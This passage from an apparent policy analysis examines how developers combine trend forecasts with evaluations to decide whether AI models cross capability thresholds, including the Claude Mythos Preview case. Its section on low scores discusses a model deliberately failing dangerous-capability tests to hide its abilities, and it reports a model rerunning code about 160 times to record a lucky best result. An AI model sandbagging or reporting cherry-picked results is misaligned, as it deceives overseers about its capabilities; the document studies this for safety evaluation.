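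Weber and colleagues interpret q as the prior probability that the earlier evidence is irrelevant to the new case. A developer can write q down before testing and defend it. Setting it to 1 would ignore the history and setting it to 0 would trust the history completely, as *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* notes of the clinical version. The width of the wide component needs the same care, because a component that spreads its probability over an enormous range gives very little to any particular reading. If it is too wide, it will never take over from the trend forecast.

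A heavy-tailed prior achieves something similar with a single curve. Let u be the distance between a possible true value and the forecast. The normal prior's pull on the estimate is u / V. For Student's t distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails, the pull is

(ν + 1)u / (νs² + u²)

where s is the curve's scale and ν, its degrees of freedom, sets how fat the tails are. With ν = 3 and s = 0.8, the pull is strongest 1.4 doublings from the forecast and weakens beyond that. After a 64-hour reading, the most probable horizon is 27 hours, the same as with the normal prior. After a 256-hour reading it is about 117 hours instead of 47. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) sets out this behaviour as the aim: a heavy-tailed prior should give much the same answer as the normal one when there is no conflict. The mixture is easier to explain to a committee, since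 q has a plain meaning and ν doesn't.

### Why 64 hours settles little

A developer cannot tell a jump from noise using one small evaluation that reads 64 hours. The density of that reading under the wide component is only 1.12 times its density under the trend component, so the reading raises the wide component's share from 10% to 11%. The result could reasonably come from a 16-hour model that got lucky or a 64-hour model that performed as usual. The choice of prior determines which explanation the developer acts on, but it cannot add the missing evidence.

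More testing can help. If four independent evaluations average 64 hours, the average is 2.1 standard deviations from the forecast and would set off the alarm. The mixture prior then gives a 67% probability of being above the threshold, compared with 61% under the normal prior. The weight on the wide component is still only 21%, so the developer can conclude that the model has probably reached the threshold without knowing whether the trend has broken.

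Schmidli and colleagues point out that if early data conflict with the prior, a trial can assign more of the remaining patients to placebo. A developer could likewise plan a modest evaluation and commit to adding long tasks if the early results conflict with the forecast. METR's suite has too few long tasks, so the developer would have to build the extra ones beforehand.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

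How much probability the wide component should get depends on how often abilities jump, which researchers have debated since 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones could not have predicted it. On a simple arithmetic test, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed near zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion.

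A larger model can pass a test that a smaller model of broadly the same kind failed. The Word in Context benchmark, for example, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. Google later trained PaLM, a model of broadly the same kind, with about eight times the compute. PaLM scored well above chance without the changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

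Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent sudden jumps in ability to the scoring. Errors compound over a long answer as they do over a long task. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time gets a whole five-digit answer right 8% of the time, and at 90% per digit it gets the whole answer right 59% of the time. If the score instead counts wrong digits, the average falls steadily from 2 to 0.5 over the same improvement.

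"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether the choice of metric can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Replacing exact-match scoring with a count of wrong characters turned the jump into a smooth rise. Adding test questions had a similar effect even under exact-match scoring, because small models that had seemed to score zero turned out to be above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Small test sets remain a problem for threshold evaluations. On a 41-problem test like OpenAI's debugging evaluation, a model that can solve 1% of such problems has about a two-in-three chance of scoring zero.

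Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that loss on six emergent tasks improved even while the scores stayed flat, but they called scoring an incomplete explanation at best, because some of the leaps were on classification tasks, which don't require long answers where errors can build up. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supported this point. On two multiple-choice exams, accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score (a squared-error measure that Schaeffer's team had recommended) all improved sharply once pre-training loss fell below a certain level.

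Compounding errors have held up well as an explanation for sudden jumps on tasks with many steps. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) plotted 19 models whose scores stayed near zero up to 2 × 10²⁵ training operations and then rose abruptly. A regression fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger models' accuracy on every intermediate step and failed only on the last. In one group of problems, the last step was a simple division, which hardly requires a new ability, so the researchers attributed the jump to accumulated errors. Ruan's team reached a similar view in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). On four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, they could often predict where scores would start to rise sharply, using only models that scored barely above chance. They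 also noted that with five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a steep but smooth curve looks like a sudden jump.

A sudden jump in ability can still matter for a threshold even if it results from the choice of metric, as the mirage argument holds. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, leaves open whether an ability should count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a binary measure and gradually under a finer one. A developer deciding on safeguards needs the binary measure, since what matters is whether the system finishes the research task. If the share of tasks completed jumps from 5% to 60% between two models, the danger has jumped too, even if success on each step improved smoothly. The finer measure can help forecast such a jump, so developers should record success on intermediate steps as well as final results.

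### When the same training gives different models

Later experiments suggest that both camps overlooked the randomness of individual training runs. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from chance differences between runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random starting points and tested them on longer additions than they had seen in training. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. A series with one model at each size could therefore show either a smooth rise or a sudden one, depending on which cluster each run fell into.

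The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure based on loss, so the choice of metric did not create them. They found the same pattern in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layer in 80 ways and continued training each version on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With 5% exam questions, most versions scored near zero because they never learned the answer format. At 10% the scores formed two clusters, and above 20% all 80 versions did about as well as guessing or better.

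If frontier abilities behave like this, a mixture distribution describes the scatter between models on a single skill better than a normal distribution does. However, the experiments used tiny models, and learning to answer in the right format is very different from learning to do research. Developers also can't repeat the experiments at full scale, since they train each frontier model once. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports predicting when small models will acquire a skill, with a warning signal that appears about 84% of the way to that point. But its method requires knowing an earlier skill that leads to the one being predicted, and for most dangerous capabilities nobody has identified such a skill.

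*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, argues that scoring or a mixture of tasks partly explains many reported jumps, but that some are real transitions. The evidence best supports this middle position. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are, and can't yet tell whether newer forecasting methods will help. Its example is adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. Such a leap doesn't need a new model, so a system that its developer correctly declared below a threshold could pass it months later because someone found a better way to use it.

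### How common jumps are

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden leaps in the history of technology. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the group examined 37 trends and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. It lists five more that each added between ten and a hundred years' worth.

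Those counts can't supply a value for q. According to AI Impacts (2019), the researchers started from about ninety suggestions, many from Facebook and Quora users and personal contacts, and mostly investigated cases that already looked discontinuous. The leaps they counted are also too large for this purpose. At METR's 131-day doubling time, the gap between a 16-hour forecast and a 256-hour model is about 17 months of progress, while the smallest of Grace's fifteen events represents ten years. A 17-month leap could upset a threshold decision but would not have made her list.

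Whether a result counts as a leap depends on the trend it is compared with. When AI Impacts (2015) projected past progress along a straight line or an exponential curve, it found eleven leaps of ten to a hundred years in the tonnage of British warships between 1637 and 1876, and six in their displacement. With a hyperbolic curve, which grows ever faster, it found no leaps of more than ten years. Similarly, if a forecaster had kept METR's long-run line after the pace picked up in 2024, models on the faster line would have looked like jumps. Some of the wide component's probability therefore covers the possibility that the forecaster is using the wrong trend.

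AI's own record is short. Even if none of the 17 models behind METR's revised trend had jumped, a jump rate as high as 16% per model would be compatible with that record at the usual 5% significance level. Claude Mythos Preview, which came out later, did depart from the trend. Giving the wide component a 10% weight implies that about 3% of new models have a true horizon at least four times the forecast, compared with 0.6% under the normal prior. Both rates are compatible with the evidence so far, and the 10% weight is a judgement.

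Progress on a single skill can be far more abrupt. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the foundation's standard testing software, which is the score to compare with earlier results. The same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The change of software therefore raised the score by 37 points, a large effect for an evaluator trying to measure a model's ability separately from its tools.

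Over the same period, ECI stayed close to its trend. Extending Epoch AI's newer slope from GPT-5 gives about 167 for early September 2026, and Epoch AI put Astra at 167.

A composite score is smooth partly because it combines many results. If one of 40 benchmarks rises by 62 points, their average rises by only about 1.6. ECI isn't a simple average, but it also pools many tests. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites a theory by Michaud and colleagues that something similar happens during training, when models learn many small skills abruptly and at different times, and these add up to a smooth curve. In the paper's own experiments, when a model acquired a skill was partly random, and altering a few of the model's internal components could bring out the skill earlier.

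A forecaster who measures scatter on ECI and applies it to a single research test will get a prior that is much too narrow. The scatter in time horizons is somewhere between that of ECI and that of a single test, because a strong model's estimate depends on a few long tasks.

A further difficulty is that a research job needs many skills at once. If a project requires ten skills and a system has nine, the system's average score will be high, but it will still fail the project. Gaining the tenth skill raises the average only a little but lets the system finish the project. Steady growth in a composite score is therefore weak evidence that the ability to do a whole job will also develop steadily. The success rates of OpenAI's agents varied widely between kinds of research task, which shows how uneven a system's skills can be.

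Barnett and Thiergart (2024) are harsher in *Declare and Justify*, arguing that nothing rules out sharp jumps, that a dangerous ability may arrive together with the milder one meant to warn of it, and that forecasters have no reliable track record. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who described predicting a model's abilities before training as "a fun guessing game". Forecasts of composite scores have done better since then. The criticism still holds for single skills, so a developer that uses a trend forecast for one has good reason to put more than 10% on the wide component.

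### Results below the trend

A score far below the forecast also conflicts with the trend. The model may be weak, or smaller than the record-setting models behind the trend, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was. If neither explanation fits, the test may have failed to bring out what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can set only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because a success proves an ability is present but a failure proves very little. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software memory flaws in the original benchmark. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

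The mixture prior handles a surprisingly low score badly. Suppose the trend has passed the threshold and points to 64 hours for a new model, but the evaluation measures only 4 hours. With 10% of the prior's weight on the wide component, the estimate moves away from the forecast and close to the measured score, just as it did for the surprisingly high reading. That is right if the trend has failed, but dangerous if the evaluation has underestimated the model.

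An evaluator can instead assign the 10% probability to a faulty evaluation, assuming that one evaluation in ten has an additional error with a standard deviation of 3 doublings. When the result conflicts sharply with the forecast, the evaluator then gives the result little weight and stays close to the forecast. The table compares the two kinds of doubt, using the running example's other numbers.

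| Case | Normal prior | 10% chance that the trend doesn't apply | 10% chance that the evaluation is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 16 hours, reading 256 hours | 65% | 90% | 23% |
| Forecast 64 hours, reading 4 hours | 8% | 2% | 54% |

Each percentage is the probability of being above the 40-hour threshold. The inputs to each row differ only in whether the forecast or the evaluation is treated as doubtful, and this reverses the verdict. Statistics can show that the two disagree, but deciding which to doubt takes other evidence. If the score is above the forecast, the evaluator can read the transcripts for cheating and rerun the model on tasks it can't have seen. If the score is below the forecast, the evaluator can improve the supporting software, allow more attempts, or train the model on similar tasks. If the score then rises towards the forecast, the first reading was too low.

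The low reading might also be deliberate. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model could recognise a test for dangerous abilities and fail it on purpose. They doubt that further training can always expose this, because such training needs examples of success, and nobody has examples for abilities beyond those of human experts. Examples do exist for much of AI research, such as bugs that engineers have already fixed, so further training is more promising for a threshold at the level of a junior researcher than for one at superhuman ability.

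A trend forecast is valuable here because the new model can't influence it. A model can lower its score by failing a test on purpose, but it can't change its release date, its training compute or the results of earlier models. A forecast based on the new model's own benchmark scores lacks this protection, since the model could lower those the same way. Earlier models could also have distorted the trend by deliberately underperforming.

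A forecast helps expose a misleadingly low score only when the score falls well below the forecast. If the forecast is 64 hours and a model scores 4, the gap gives the evaluator a reason to investigate. But if the forecast is 16 hours and a model with a true horizon of 256 hours holds its score down to 16, the result matches the trend. The posterior probability that the model is above the threshold is then about 2%, and the forecast has made the false result more convincing.

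## Thresholds defined as faster progress than the trend

In the running example, the threshold is fixed at 40 hours, so a developer can judge whether a model is beyond it without asking whether the trend has changed. A developer reaches a rate threshold when the trend itself changes and AI progress becomes much faster than it used to be.

### What the companies have written

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have rate thresholds for AI research. The July version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives two ways to reach its threshold. The first is a level threshold, met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double a baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated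 research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of progress in one year. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, effective training resources grow ninefold. At double the rate, they would grow 81-fold in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity is a much weaker condition, because progress also depends on computing power and each extra hour of research tends to yield less than the one before.

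| Company and version | Required speed-up | Baseline | Duration | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twofold | Expected rate without significant AI contributions, and the fastest extended rate seen without them | Not fixed, though doubling refers to a year's progress | Plausibly a substantial cause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Fivefold | Progress in 2024 | "Several months" | The model causes the speed-up |
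| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially accelerating" | "Historical rates" | Not stated | Developers have used the model to accelerate AI development |

OpenAI gives the example of speeding up the step from its model o1 to o3 to four weeks, which implies that the step took about 20 weeks in 2024. On 1 September, OpenAI still judged Astra by this framework, although a revision was under way.

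Anthropic has changed its baseline several times. A version history from Anthropic (2026) shows that February's policy referred to progress between 2018 and 2024. By late April the company had replaced that with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions. In July it added the fastest rate it had seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models, and progress now has to be double both rates.

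The July version also settles a case raised in discussion, in which overall progress is steady but Anthropic estimates that it would be dramatically slower without AI. The company would not count the threshold as reached, because AI might simply keep offsetting a slowdown elsewhere. This fits the aim of catching the start of runaway self-improvement. However, a company whose models supplied half of its progress would be below the threshold, and if the cause of the slowdown then disappeared, its pace could double at once.

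The post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that a fivefold pace over several months lets about three years of progress accumulate before the threshold takes effect. That figure depends on what "several" means, since at five times the old pace, three months produces 15 months of progress, and three years of progress takes a little over seven months. The post also objects that OpenAI never defines a generational improvement, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the GPT-5.5 system card. It proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. That would be a level threshold, which a trend can forecast, but two months is more than four doublings beyond the 16 hours at which METR's suite stops being reliable.

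### A prior that contains the answer

A model can follow the trend exactly and still reach a level threshold. In the running example, the 16-hour forecast lowers the probability that the model is above 40 hours. But at METR's 131-day doubling time, the trend passes 40 hours about six months later, and from then on the forecast raises that probability.

A model that follows the trend cannot reach a threshold defined as faster progress than the trend, because the ratio of the new pace to the old one stays at 1 however long the trend lasts. A prior centred on the old trend therefore favours the conclusion that the threshold has not been reached, and it pulls every higher measurement towards that conclusion.

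The update formula shows how strong the pull is. It shrinks a new model's gain over its predecessor towards the gain the trend predicts. Dividing by the predicted gain turns this into a statement about pace:

shrunk ratio = 1 + w × (measured ratio − 1)

With the running example's weight of 0.39 on the evaluation, a measured pace of twice the trend gives an estimate of 1.39 times the trend, and a measured pace of five times the trend gives 2.56. The developer would have to measure 3.6 times the trend to conclude that the pace had doubled, and 11.3 times to conclude that it had increased fivefold. A wider forecast pulls the estimate less strongly, but still toward the trend pace.

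The problem is worse for the word "expect" in Anthropic's policy, which lets the company act before its scores show a doubling. An evaluator who forecasts by extending the old trend will always expect the old pace, so that part of the threshold could never take effect. Forecasting an acceleration requires judging what the current models will contribute to their successors.

Evaluators still have reason to distrust a sudden speed-up, because scores are noisy and calculating the pace from two models released close together magnifies the noise. They need a prior for the ratio of the current pace to the trend, based on how often the pace has changed. That prior should not be concentrated near 1, since the pace of ECI nearly doubled in April 2024. Reasoning models may account for that speed-up, which is a reason to include the cause of an acceleration in the threshold's definition.

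### Five times a frozen baseline

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that a model crosses when it makes progress at no less than five times the trend rate for at least three months. They think all three companies have in effect already accepted this threshold. They chose three months to match the extra progress that the companies' thresholds imply. A year at twice the trend produces one extra year of progress, and so do three months at five times the trend, because each month produces four extra months. A fivefold pace requires more capable AI than a twofold one, so they treat it as a minimum that a company with a twofold threshold could accept. Google DeepMind's wording is loose enough to be consistent with the proposal.

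Their test uses a capability index such as ECI and a company's own record-setting models. The recent rate is

r = (score of the new model − score of an earlier model) / years between their releases

The earlier model is the most recent record-setter that is at least three months older. The company has crossed the threshold if r is at least five times the baseline rate r₀.

The baseline has to stay fixed because a moving one would rise with the acceleration it is meant to detect. Suppose the pace of progress rises by 50% every year. A developer that updates its baseline each year will always measure a pace 1.5 times the baseline, so it will never cross a fivefold threshold. If the baseline stays fixed at the first year, the pace is 1.5 times the baseline after one year, 2.25 times after two, 3.4 times after three and 5.1 times after four.

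For level thresholds, by contrast, a forecaster should refit the trend to recent models to keep the forecast current. A developer with both kinds of threshold needs an updated trend line to forecast what its next model can do and a frozen one to measure whether progress has sped up.

Freezing the baseline also requires choosing which years it covers. Anterola and colleagues leave open whether to use 2018–2024, which gives a more precise estimate, or 2024 alone, which gives a higher baseline if progress had already sped up by then. The choice could decide a verdict, because on Epoch AI's public index, a baseline from before the April 2024 speed-up would nearly double every ratio.

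With a baseline of about 16 points a year, both thresholds require 16 extra points, so they are equally easy to distinguish from noise once their full periods have passed. Assuming a standard error of two points for each model's score (the real error varies), the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.8, and 16 extra points would be unmistakable. After only three months, a doubling adds four extra points, or about 1.4 standard errors. The twofold threshold is more cautious in principle, but a developer that waits for clear evidence will take most of a year to declare it reached.

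A company can also lower its measured pace by delaying a release, since the extra days increase the denominator. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, and suggest outside audits in case companies hold models back to stay under the threshold.

### Measuring the pace to Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues tested their proposal on Claude Mythos Preview, using approximate AECI scores read from a chart that Anthropic published. The previous record-setter, Claude Opus 4.6, was only two months older, so they measured progress from Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and was released 134 days before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored 161, a gain of 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. For the baseline, they used the step from Claude 3 Opus, at 122, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 138, which took 357 days and gives 16.4 points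 a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well short of 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, had introduced a similar measure called the slope ratio. Anthropic split the history of its own record-setting models at a chosen model, fitted a straight line to each side and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this three times, using each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. The table shows the lowest and highest results beside those of Anterola and colleagues.

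| Method | Earlier pace, points a year | Later pace, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, breakpoint at Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Anterola and colleagues, from Opus 4.5 | 16.4 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Anterola and colleagues, from Opus 4.6 | 16.4 | 53.9 | 3.29 |
| Anthropic, breakpoint at Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The two methods can give different ratios even when both start from Opus 4.5, because a fitted line need not pass through any model's actual score. The ratios that start from Opus 4.6 depend on a gap of 61 days between two models. All four ratios are below OpenAI's multiple of five, and Anthropic's multiple of two falls within their range.

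The score for Mythos Preview is uncertain. AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and most of those benchmarks are too easy to measure a model this strong precisely. Anthropic says that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower the score, and that the error bars are large. Anthropic also repeated the calculation for each earlier release, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out.

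An evaluator might respond to the uncertainty by shrinking the score towards the trend. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models. Moving the score halfway back to the line, by 2.9 points, leaves a gain of 13.1 points over Opus 4.5 and lowers the ratio from 2.66 to about 2.2. Removing four points would lower it to about 2. The adjustment doesn't affect whether the model meets a fivefold threshold, but it could decide whether it meets a twofold one, and it assumes that models usually follow the old pace.

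Other measures showed a smaller leap. Naam used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's scores to the public ECI scale and found a smaller jump, although at least one converted score, for Claude 3 Opus, doesn't match the public figure. Mythos Preview also barely changed the UK AI Security Institute's software trend. If Anthropic's internal benchmarks favour abilities that it trains for, part of the bend in AECI may come from the choice of benchmarks. That choice would not explain why the institute found Mythos Preview far above its own trend in hacking.

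### Why Anthropic declared the threshold not reached

Anthropic uses the slope ratio to rule out AI-driven acceleration, because if progress has not sped up, AI cannot have sped it up. When progress has sped up, the company has to ask whether AI caused it. In April it concluded that progress had sped up but that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, a conclusion it said it held "with less confidence than for any prior model".

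Anthropic's most direct argument came from interviews with the people behind the gains it could identify, who reported making the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. That would explain the bend in the trend without any feedback loop. Outsiders can check this argument less than the others, because Anthropic kept the details secret and shared more only with external reviewers.

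Anthropic also reasoned that the slope measures past progress, so even if AI caused an acceleration, the cause would be the earlier models used to build Mythos Preview, not Mythos Preview itself. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), calls this reasoning backward, because if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger one should produce more. He treats it as a minor or moderate flaw, but his objection is sound for a policy that covers expected as well as observed acceleration. Anterola and colleagues agree with Anthropic that the measure lags but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a model that crosses a threshold based on past progress will probably speed up progress further, so their threshold is a conservative minimum.

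In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic employees reported several cases in which Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only the positive claims, so it may have missed contributions nobody had reported.

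The main ground for the declaration was that employees had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, made this judgement by talking to employees and watching research progress. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but did not hold those discussions this time.

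The company published examples of failures. In one, the user had to ask twice for fact-checking and still found errors in a technical tutorial. In another, the model reran the same code about 160 times to get a lucky timing, then recorded a measurement about two standard deviations better than its stable median as its best result.

Formal tests could no longer support the conclusion that the model was below the capability threshold. Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds on the research tasks that Anthropic had used to show that earlier models were too weak. Three of those tasks had a mark for 40 hours of human work, and it passed that mark on two of them. An outside partner gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The partner estimated that the same work would take an experienced engineer several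 days to a week. But the task was well defined and easy to check, so it suited AI systems better than most research does.

Daily use of the model is evidence about whether it can replace researchers, but Anthropic needed a conclusion about the rate of progress. To connect the two, it argued that dramatic acceleration would require either abilities broad enough to replace many senior staff or extreme abilities in a few central areas, and that the second would be obvious to the people working there. The argument is plausible, but it makes the verdict depend on a few insiders' judgement about how research works. A trend forecast could not have replaced that judgement, because a forecast does not show who caused progress to depart from it.

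### How much help would double progress

Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff on how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. The company estimated that this raised overall progress by less than twofold, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It also estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times as much help.

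Greenblatt disputes the last figure. He separates progress into better methods, which he thinks account for about two thirds of the total, and larger training runs, which account for the rest. Progress in methods depends on labour and on the computing power available for experiments:

progress in methods = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is the speed-up of labour and C is the growth in computing power for experiments. L = 4 means that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster. With C unchanged, L = 4 makes progress in methods about 2.15 times faster and total progress about 1.75 times faster. Doubling the rate of total progress takes an L of about 5.3, far below the 40 that Anthropic's estimate implies.

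The result depends on the exponent for labour, and Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the result of his formula for each value.

| Exponent for labour | Speed-up of total progress at L = 4 | L needed to double total progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The same formula gives Anthropic's figure only if the exponent is about 0.25, just outside his range. At the other end of the range, a true fourfold speed-up would meet the twofold condition. He also reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model in which doubling progress takes about an eightfold speed-up.

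Greenblatt does not believe the fourfold figure and guesses that the real one is about 1.55, which in his formula speeds up total progress by less than 20%. He also complains that Anthropic did not say what its survey had asked. Anthropic later described the survey as an informal, opt-in poll with 130 responses and warned against treating quick reactions as reliable figures. Greenblatt and Anthropic therefore agree that Mythos Preview had not doubled progress, but they would disagree if staff later reported a genuine tenfold speed-up. Total progress would then be about 2.7 times the old pace under Greenblatt's central formula, but still less than twice the old pace under Anthropic's reasoning.

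Anterola and colleagues suggest looking at less subjective evidence, such as whether benchmarks of AI research skills are speeding up as well as the general index, and whether the company has sharply increased its computing power, which could explain an acceleration without automation. They also argue that faster progress may justify extra safeguards whatever its cause, since it brings biological and cyber risks closer too. A developer could then skip determining the cause, but Anthropic rejects this view because a company that simply hired more people or bought more computers would trigger the threshold.

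### What later models showed

Claude Opus 4.7 provided an early test nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic fitted a line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the line, within the usual error, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. That put Opus 4.7 less than a month ahead of the old trend and Mythos Preview about five months ahead.

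This is consistent with Mythos Preview being an exception, perhaps because it was larger than the Opus models. But it is weak evidence about AI-driven acceleration, because Anthropic had used Mythos Preview widely internally only since 24 February, which left less than two months for it to help with Opus 4.7. The result also had no effect on the slope ratio, which counts only models that set a new record. A developer could therefore release several models on the old trend without lowering its measured acceleration.

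METR's later estimate pointed the other way, to a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic (1.3 to 3 times). Because this estimate is so close to a twofold threshold, the choice of prior can affect the conclusion. If the interval covers 95% of the probability and the errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, a flat prior gives a 50% chance that the true speed-up is at least twofold.

If an evaluator adds a prior centred on no acceleration, with a standard deviation of half a doubling (so the pace usually stays within a factor of 1.4 of the old one), the chance falls to 15%. If the prior is centred on a speed-up of 1.3, the top of the range that Greenblatt had expected for the year, the chance is 26%. If METR had already taken the old trend into account in its own estimate, either prior would count the trend twice.

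Whether Anthropic credits a speedup to AI or to its human researchers can affect the baseline as well as the verdict on whether the threshold has been met. To meet the threshold in the July policy, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest extended rate that Anthropic has seen without significant AI contributions. If the company credits a faster period to its researchers, and the period lasts for three generations of models, the faster pace raises the baseline. With the slopes in Anthropic's chart, that could increase the required pace from about 31 points a year to about 58.

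## From a probability to a declaration

Combining a forecast with an evaluation gives a developer a probability that the model has reached the threshold, but the developer's safety framework ties safeguards to a yes-or-no judgment. The developer therefore has to decide how likely a crossing must be before it acts.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

A false alarm means declaring that a model has reached the threshold when it hasn't, so that the developer buys safeguards or stops work for nothing. A miss is the opposite mistake, and it leaves a dangerous system running without the safeguards. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Declaring the threshold reached has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because the developer pays F only if the model is really below it. Declaring it not reached has an expected cost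 of pM. The first is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

The cut-off depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so the developer doesn't have to measure how bad each one is separately. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/5, or 20%. A developer that waits until a crossing is more likely than not treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

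In the running example, the 20% cut-off gives different declarations under different priors. The mixture prior in the table puts 10% of its weight on the wide component.

| Prior | Probability of being above 40 hours after the 64-hour reading | Reading needed to declare | Chance of missing a 64-hour model | Chance of a false alarm for a 16-hour model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19% | 66 hours | 52% | 2% |
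| Mixture | 25% | 55 hours | 41% | 4% |
| Flat in doublings | 75% | 22 hours | 6% | 32% |

The developer declares the threshold reached under the mixture and flat priors, but not under the normal one. The 19% probability under the normal prior is so close to the cut-off that raising the forecast's standard deviation from 0.80 to 0.81 doublings would reverse the decision, as would moving a little over 1% of the prior's weight to the wide component. Nobody can estimate either quantity that precisely. If the normal prior is right, the choice hardly matters, because the expected loss, measured in false alarms, is 0.81 for declaring and 0.77 for not declaring. If the mixture prior is right, the expected loss is 0.75 for declaring and about 1.0 for not declaring.

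The rule also treats all misses alike, although missing a 400-hour model is surely worse than missing a 41-hour one. Suppose the harm from a miss grows in proportion to the number of doublings beyond the threshold. The developer then needs the expected overshoot, which is 0.07 doublings under the normal prior and 0.13 under the mixture. Switching priors raises the probability of a crossing by less than a third but nearly doubles the expected harm from a miss, so the tails of the prior matter even more than one would think from the probabilities alone.

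Needlessly monitoring a model's runs does much less harm than needlessly halting development, so a developer can use a separate cut-off for each safeguard. If, for monitoring, a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 4.8%. The forecast in the running example gives a probability of 4.9% by itself, which would justify the extra monitoring before anyone had run a test.

### Where the burden of proof lies

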